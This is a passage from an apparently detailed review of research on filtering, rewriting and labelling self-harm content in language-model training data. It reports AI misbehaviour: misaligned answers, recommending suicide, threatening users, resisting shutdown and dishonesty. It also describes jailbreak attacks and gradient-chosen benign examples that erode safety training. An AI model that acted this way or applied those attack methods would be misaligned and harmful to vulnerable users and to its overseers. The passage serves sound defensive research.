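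The difference between human-written and model-written data may come from the form of the text. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Vetter and colleagues that traced misalignment-related features back to pretraining documents. They found that an instruction-and-response structure, or phrasing typical of a language model, seems important for turning these features into bad behaviour.

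When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly reword some harmless datasets, models trained on the reworded versions produced less garbled text and fewer misaligned answers. Rewording seems to help a model learn from text without becoming incoherent. It might also make harmful answers easier to learn from, which could be a problem for datasets built by rewording forum threads, but the researchers didn't test this. Until someone does, developers should screen reworded pairs at least as strictly as the originals.

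### Which bad examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some bad advice does more damage than others. Each training example slightly changes a model's internal numbers, and the gradient describes the direction and size of those changes. The researchers calculated the gradient that would make the model's answers to a set of test questions more misaligned, then gave high influence scores to training examples whose gradients pointed in a similar direction.

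The training examples were all bad career advice. The scores were checked by removing a fifth of the examples, fine-tuning the model on the rest, and repeating this with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. Examples were also removed according to scores from WildGuard, a moderation model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
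| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored as most harmful | Little change |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored as least harmful | About 47% |

Removing the weaker examples of bad advice can make a model worse, apparently because they had been diluting the more damaging ones that remain. The weaker examples were still harmful, since a model trained only on them also became misaligned. Even removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate of misalignment by only 5 percentage points, so a filter that catches a small part of the bad advice may achieve very little if most of the dataset is bad.

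Moderation models are still useful for separating good advice from bad. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of each, WildGuard distinguished them almost perfectly, and removing examples by its score changed misalignment about as much as removing them by influence. WildGuard was weaker at ranking the bad examples against each other. That matters little to a developer who plans to delete all of them, but more to one who can have people review only a few.

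The researchers also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety, potential for harm and the vulnerability of the user. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but neither quality predicted influence well. The pattern of clear errors doesn't quite match the finding that subtly wrong advice has a slightly larger effect. Nobody has yet explained what makes an example influential.

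The ranking also differs between models. On car advice, the correlation between different models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated training runs of the same model. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Developers looking for the most damaging examples should therefore calculate influence with the model they plan to train.

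### How models complete dangerous text

Evidence about pretraining is harder to interpret. Mendu and colleagues built a test called HAVOC from 10,376 snippets of web pages. They cut each snippet in two and had six base models continue from the opening. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers labeled openings and completions as safe, topical (neutral discussion) or toxic, using the same GPT-4o prompt as in their web survey. The table shows how often the completions were toxic.

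| Opening | Toxic for self-inflicted harm | Toxic in any category |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Safe or topical | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Toxic | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| All openings | 6.3% | 26.7% |

For openings that were not already toxic, self-inflicted harm had the highest rate of the five categories, and the rates were similar across the six models. A base model can therefore turn a neutral discussion of suicide or dieting into something dangerous.

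These results don't show that harmful pages in the training data caused the toxic completions, because the test has no comparison model trained on filtered text. The researchers leave that experiment to future work. A base model is trained to continue text plausibly, so it will often continue a toxic opening with more toxic text, even if its training data contained few harmful pages.

The test's design and scoring also push the rates up. The researchers cut each snippet at the point most likely to lead to a toxic completion. When the opening was toxic, GPT-4o labelled the opening and completion together, so the opening alone could lead to a toxic label. The labelling prompt is also prone to false positives for self-inflicted harm. The test is better suited to comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data than to estimating how often a chatbot would give dangerous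 advice.

### Examples that no content filter would flag

Harmless-looking examples can also weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, chosen by their gradients, made a model comply with over 70% of harmful requests. With 100 random examples, the figure was 13%. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions.

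Reddy and colleagues looked for such examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They calculated a gradient for each one and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples, about 188,000, whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has adjustable values, so the researchers had to compress it. They used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and considered only its last four blocks of layers. For each layer, they reduced the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximated the grid with two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. This meant storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. If *u′* and *v′* are the lists for an unsafe answer, the similarity is

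Σ (*u* · *u′*)(*v* · *v′*)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and the sum runs over the layers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

The researchers tested whether safety had improved by fine-tuning three small models on different versions of the data. They attacked each model with an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. For comparison, they had an LLM judge rate every example for safety and removed the worst-rated 20%. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

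| Model | All of Tulu 3 | After the LLM judge's removals | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate for all three models, by 22% in relative terms for Qwen, while the judge made little difference. Models trained on SafeTulu were also the most resistant to a second attack, which leads up to a harmful request over several messages. They usually did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, maths and coding.

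The comparison suggests that little of the weakness in these models came from text that looked dangerous. It doesn't show that LLM judges are poor at finding harmful answers, because the judge had to pick out a fifth of the data however much of it looked unsafe. The researchers describe Tulu 3 as very clean, so most of what the judge removed was probably harmless. A judge would have more to find in a forum dataset with many harmful answers.

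Unlike content filtering, this method removed examples that a human reviewer looking for self-harm content would have no reason to remove. In one maths collection, the removed examples contained error messages from failed computer programs more often than the remaining ones did. In other parts of the data, the method tended to remove simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. The researchers suggest that very direct examples may teach a model to comply at once, but they stress that this is only a possible explanation.

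It's also unclear how well the method would work on self-harm content. The researchers tested general safety rather than specific harms, and someone in distress is more likely to ask a plain question than to use an automated attack. A developer could try comparing training examples with unsafe answers about self-harm only.

The small Qwen model's ranking helped three different models, which seems to conflict with the findings of Paulo and colleagues, but removing a fifth of a dataset requires only a rough ranking. Reddy and colleagues also found that gradient comparisons don't always carry over between models. In a separate test, they measured how often an insecure coding example scored as more similar than a secure one to a misaligned model's harmful answers. This happened 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

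### Side effects that people fail to predict

A dataset can look ordinary and still make a model recommend self-harm. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such effects for eight kinds of behaviour, including self-harm advice, threats against the user and resistance to being shut down. Its collection contains 6,575 datasets, many of which look as natural as real fine-tuning data.

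Machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check and were excluded, leaving 168 predictions from 21 people. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The random-guessing rate is that high because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, people were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

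A frontier language model did better, scoring 86% under the first scoring rule and 57% under the stricter one, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused. An LLM judge might therefore help by predicting what a dataset will do to a model, as well as by labelling each answer. But the study gave people and models a list of eight behaviours to choose from, which a developer doesn't have.

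The researchers produced all of these datasets artificially, so the results don't show how often such datasets occur naturally. The effects were also often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. But real cases do occur. Ye and colleagues mention a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest.

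Developers can miss such effects when they read the data, so they also need to test the trained model. The helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide in reply to ordinary questions about life problems, so a test should include such questions as well as direct questions about self-harm. If a model gives dangerous advice in 3.5% of its answers, a random sample of 100 answers has a 97% chance of containing at least one case. If the rate is 0.1%, a sample needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of containing one. Running the same test before fine-tuning shows whether the new data caused the problem or the model already had it.

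## What removal costs, and when to rewrite or label instead

In the worked example, the filter with a 1% false-positive rate removes 9,960 harmless question-and-answer pairs. A self-harm filter rarely flags pairs about unrelated topics, such as recipes, so many of these pairs will discuss self-harm without encouraging it.

Suppose 20,000 of the million pairs are harmless self-harm content, such as disclosures and supportive replies, and half of the false alarms fall among them. The filter then deletes 4,980 of these pairs, about a quarter of the text that could teach a model how to respond to someone in distress, even though the overall false-positive rate looks small.

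### What a model could lose

Recovery accounts are at particular risk of removal because their writers usually name what they recovered from. A filter that depends on explicit wording could delete these accounts, along with prevention advice, and keep indirect encouragement of self-harm.

Deleting disclosures removes examples of how people talk about their own distress, including the jokes, slang and half-finished sentences. Users will write to the model this way whether or not its training data included such examples.

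Removal may also make a model worse at recognising a crisis. People in danger don't always say so outright, so a model has to connect details that mean little separately, such as a recent loss and a goodbye. It learns these connections from text in which the details appear together.

All of these drawbacks are inferences from the kinds of mistakes that filters make. The experiments below removed toxic or dangerous text in general, and their main results either combine many kinds of harm or concern one other than self-harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises similar concerns about filtering in general, including errors, damage to dataset quality and cultural bias, and adds that whether a text is harmful depends on context.

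### An audit of what filters remove

The most detailed recent check on over-removal is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which studied sentences that mention gender or regional origin, not self-harm. The researchers ran four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl: a list of slurs, the sexual word list used for C4, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, and HateBERT. They also ran three moderation models, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

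Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a moderation model had flagged.

The first figure would mean a precision of only 11.5%, but it doesn't estimate the filters' precision on the web because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases. The students also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

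The students' reasons are more useful for self-harm screening than the percentages. The researchers asked what harm could come from keeping each sentence and from removing it. Students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information (76 sentences), and they thought 16 sentences were worth keeping as first-person testimony. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, which involves skin and blood, but a student wanted to keep it for people who have the condition.

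First-person testimony is a good reason to keep many disclosures too. Practical information is not a safe reason to keep a text, because usable instructions for self-harm are also practical. Screeners could still borrow the two questions, since a labeller who is asked only about the harm of keeping a text has no reason to consider what would be lost by removing it.

The audit also found that errors affect some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Llama Guard, the figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. Running such filters before a self-harm filter may remove disclosures by transgender people before anyone has checked them for self-harm. Measuring the false-positive rate separately for each group's disclosures would show whether this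 happens.

### Does removing bad text make a model safer?

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on differently filtered data. To filter for toxicity, the researchers scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it.

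That weakness remained even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the identification task. The models that did best had been pretrained on data put through the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Later training may therefore not make up for missing pretraining text when a developer wants a model to recognise cruelty or distress.

Heavy filtering also lowered scores on ordinary question answering. The average fell by 2.7% when the filter removed 39% of the data, by 0.7% when it removed 5%, and not at all when it removed 2%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less data may explain part of the loss. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a filter for writing quality that removed more than half of the data slightly raised the average.

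A self-harm filter that flags 1.3% of a dataset is closest to the mildest of these toxicity filters, so it is unlikely to make a model noticeably worse at general questions. It is more likely to make the model worse at recognising and answering people in distress. A standard benchmark would not show this, so developers would have to test for it separately.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic pretraining text could be helpful. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores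 on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on general examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but less toxic after each of these methods. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning was small, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting normal text. Once 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the training data, adding more made steering less effective again.

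The researchers' explanation is geometric. A model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If *v* is the direction for one concept, its entanglement is

max |*v* · *w*|

where *w* runs over the directions of all the other concepts and every direction has length 1. At 0, the concept is completely separate from the others. At 1, the model can't change it without changing another concept equally. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and it became less so as the researchers added examples. On this account, a model that has seen little toxic text can't be steered away from toxicity without disturbing unrelated abilities.

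This is a reason to keep self-harm content, but a much weaker reason to keep harmful answers. Disclosures, prevention pages and supportive replies may give a model enough examples to form a clear concept of self-harm. The 10% share is also far above the 0.07% of harmful pairs in the worked example's retained set. Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, which mainly detects insults, threats and profanity, so a harmful answer written in a warm, polite tone could receive a low toxicity score.

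### Why dangerous biology is a different case

Filtering has worked well at keeping technical knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed about 8% of pretraining documents. In the last part of training, a second version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

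Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics and barely changed their scores on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The effect of filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

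There are reasons to doubt that this would work for self-harm advice. The researchers removed precise biological facts found in a small, specialised set of documents, whereas self-harm advice can fit in a sentence, and much of it is common knowledge that also appears in news reports, fiction and medical text. To keep a model from learning it, a filter would have to remove a great deal of ordinary writing, including safety information that the model needs.

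Self-harm advice is also easier to train back into a filtered model than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone trying to restore dangerous biology would struggle to get good data, and note that one such collection, with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Restoring a few sentences of bad advice doesn't require an expensive dataset. The filtered models could also use dangerous facts that the researchers put in the prompt, so a filtered model with web search could still pass on what it found.

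The largest difference is that encouraging self-harm requires no special knowledge. A model can write "Probably, yes" without having learned any facts about self-harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but is less effective against a tendency to behave in a certain way. A harmful answer may involve either. The biology results therefore give some support for deleting detailed instructions, but very little reason to expect that deletion will stop a model from agreeing with someone's hopelessness.

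### Rewriting and labelling the text

The main test of alternatives to deletion is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) using a language model and a small classifier, and took the higher score. Their rubric gives a 3 to brief mentions of self-harm and a 4 to text that encourages it. What happened next depended on the score:

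- A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive.
- It turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned some of these into articles with a moral lesson.
- In a further version, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe text, equal to 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, it considers several continuations at once and drops the half that are most likely to lead to the marker.

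The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data. They then gave each one ordinary chat and safety training, fine-tuned it on school maths problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The maths step matters because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
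|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers and guided writing | About 8% |

Training only on the safest pages, those with a score of 0, made the model slightly less safe than training without a filter. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. But their filter was much stricter than one that removes harmful answers, because even mild profanity gives a page a score of 1. A narrow self-harm filter would leave most of the unsafe text in place.

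When the researchers added the marker only during fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests. Developers who want to use labels this way should therefore add them before pretraining.

These results cover harmful requests in general. The researchers rewrote some self-harm text, but the figures above don't show how the models answered people in distress. Some of the methods would also need to change. The rewriting prompts specify scripts that suit middle-school pupils, which would turn a disclosure into a lesson about disclosures, and the model would no longer learn from the first-person language that made the original worth keeping.

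Another problem is that the prompts require the language model to keep the original ideas. That is sensible for a page about a historical atrocity, but when an answer explains how to self-harm, the explanation itself is the danger, and the rewrite may keep it in a kinder tone.

### What the 2026 follow-ups add

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten data and changed only when it entered training. One model received it from the start, and two others received it after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens. A fourth was trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the fourth was the least safe straight after pretraining, and the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. With the marker-guided method, starting from the beginning worked best.

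The models that started on rewritten text earlier were also trained on more of it, so timing isn't the only difference between them. Sam and colleagues point out that more rewritten text didn't consistently make a model safer. For someone screening forum data, the useful finding is that rewritten text can still help if it is added partway through pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They studied how AI systems behave, for example whether they deceive people or resist shutdown. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked each to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The second column of results covers scenarios for which they had written no matching training documents.

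| Pretraining data | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, so it may be useful for more than removing knowledge. But adding good examples helped much more, although they made up only about 1% of the training data. The advantage lasted through later chat and safety training. The researchers also got most of it by adding the examples only in the final tenth of training, so a developer could try this without retraining from scratch.

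After the later training, the model that had seen extra bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that some bad text can make later correction easier. By analogy, adding good answers to questions about self-harm may help more than deleting bad ones, but a multiple-choice test of AI behaviour is very different from a conversation with someone who wants to die.

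Later training can undo some of what a developer does before training. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models became more likely to produce unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on safe data alone, no matter how carefully the researchers had filtered the pretraining images. Text models may behave differently, but this finding is another reason to test the finished model as well as the data.

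### What to do with a flagged pair

In the worked example, three out of four flagged pairs are harmless, so flagged pairs should first go to a better filter or a person. Those that turn out to be harmless should go back into the dataset unchanged. One model that Maini and colleagues tried mistakenly scored a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses as clearly unsafe, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

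Deleting a harmful pair is the quickest choice and the easiest to check. It suits answers with usable instructions, which contain little worth keeping. But it also removes the question, and if many of the deleted questions come from people in distress, the model trains on fewer questions from the users it most needs to understand.

Deleting only the answer lets the model still learn in pretraining from how the person describes their situation in the question. If the question itself contains dangerous detail, it should be deleted too. Editing inside documents is practical on a large scale, since Reflection scrubbed sensitive personal information from its whole pretraining corpus. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) covers filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

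A question without an answer is often useless for fine-tuning, because many developers compute the training signal only on the answer. It is better to replace a harmful answer with another reply from the same thread. The developer would have to screen that reply too, because forum users who voted up one harmful answer may have voted up others.

Writing a safe answer to the same question takes the most work but has the best indirect support. Maini and colleagues got large improvements from training on refusals and moral lessons, and Tice and colleagues got them from training on good examples. In one result that involves self-harm directly, training on correct health advice stopped OpenAI's helpful-only model from recommending suicide in tests.

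A safe answer should do more than refuse. In Maini and colleagues' template, the assistant declines, explains why the request is inappropriate and perhaps suggests an alternative. But someone who asks "Would my family be better off without me?" hasn't made an inappropriate request. They need a serious answer that offers support and encourages them to contact someone who can help. If every safe answer is the same short referral to a helpline, the model may learn to give that reply to anyone who mentions sadness.

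The answer also has to be correct. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of biology papers, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. False information about self-harm would be worse, because a user could act on it.

If a clinician needed five minutes per answer, replacing all 3,320 harmful answers in the worked example would take about 277 hours, which is feasible for a fine-tuning set. For pretraining data, a language model would have to write the answers, and clinicians could check a sample. In preference data, the developer can use the new answer as the preferred one and keep the original as the rejected one. The two should be similar in length and style, or the model may learn to prefer the new answer's length or style rather than its content.

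Adding a label keeps the text but marks it as harmful. Labeling depends on precise filtering much more than deletion does. Maini and colleagues never put their marker in safe text, so that it would reliably indicate danger. If a developer marked every flagged pair in the worked example, most of the markers would be on harmless text, much of it supportive. A model that avoids the marker could then learn to avoid the replies that people in distress need. Labels are also less effective if the finished system doesn't use them when it generates text.

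Surrounding a flagged passage with an explanation does little damage if the passage was harmless, so false alarms matter less than they do with deletion or a marker. This method suits long pages in which one comment romanticises self-harm and the rest is worth keeping. It doesn't suit instructions, for the reason given above, or disclosures, which would no longer sound like the person who wrote them.

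Finally, a developer can keep harmful answers out of the main model's training data but use them to train and test classifiers. Real harmful answers are rare and upsetting to collect, so throwing them away means someone will have to find more later. The collection needs restricted access because it would be dangerous if it leaked. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the biology documents they filtered out.

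The table recommends which of these choices to use for different kinds of pair. "Inferred" means the recommendation is based on experiments with other topics or on reasoning about how training works.

| Kind of pair | In pretraining | In fine-tuning or preference data | Tested on self-harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with usable instructions | Delete the answer, and the question if it contains dangerous detail; keep a restricted copy for classifiers | Replace with a safe answer, or delete the pair | Inferred; O'Brien and colleagues tested deletion on biology |
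| Answer that encourages self-harm without instructions | Write a safe answer, or delete the harmful one | Write a safe answer; in preference data, keep the original as the rejected one | Partly; Maini and colleagues included such text but combined the results with other harms |
| Disclosure or recovery story with little detail about self-harm | Keep unchanged | Keep if it is a good reply to the question | Inferred |
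| Sound health or prevention advice, flagged by mistake | Keep unchanged | Keep after a clinician has checked it | Partly; correct health advice stopped one OpenAI model from recommending suicide in tests |
| Long thread with one harmful passage | Remove the passage, or rewrite the page with an explanation if it contains no instructions | Use only the safe replies | Partly for rewriting, with results combined; otherwise inferred |
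| Pair on which trained labellers disagree | Keep without a marker, unless it may contain instructions | Leave out, or ask a clinician to write a new answer | Inferred |
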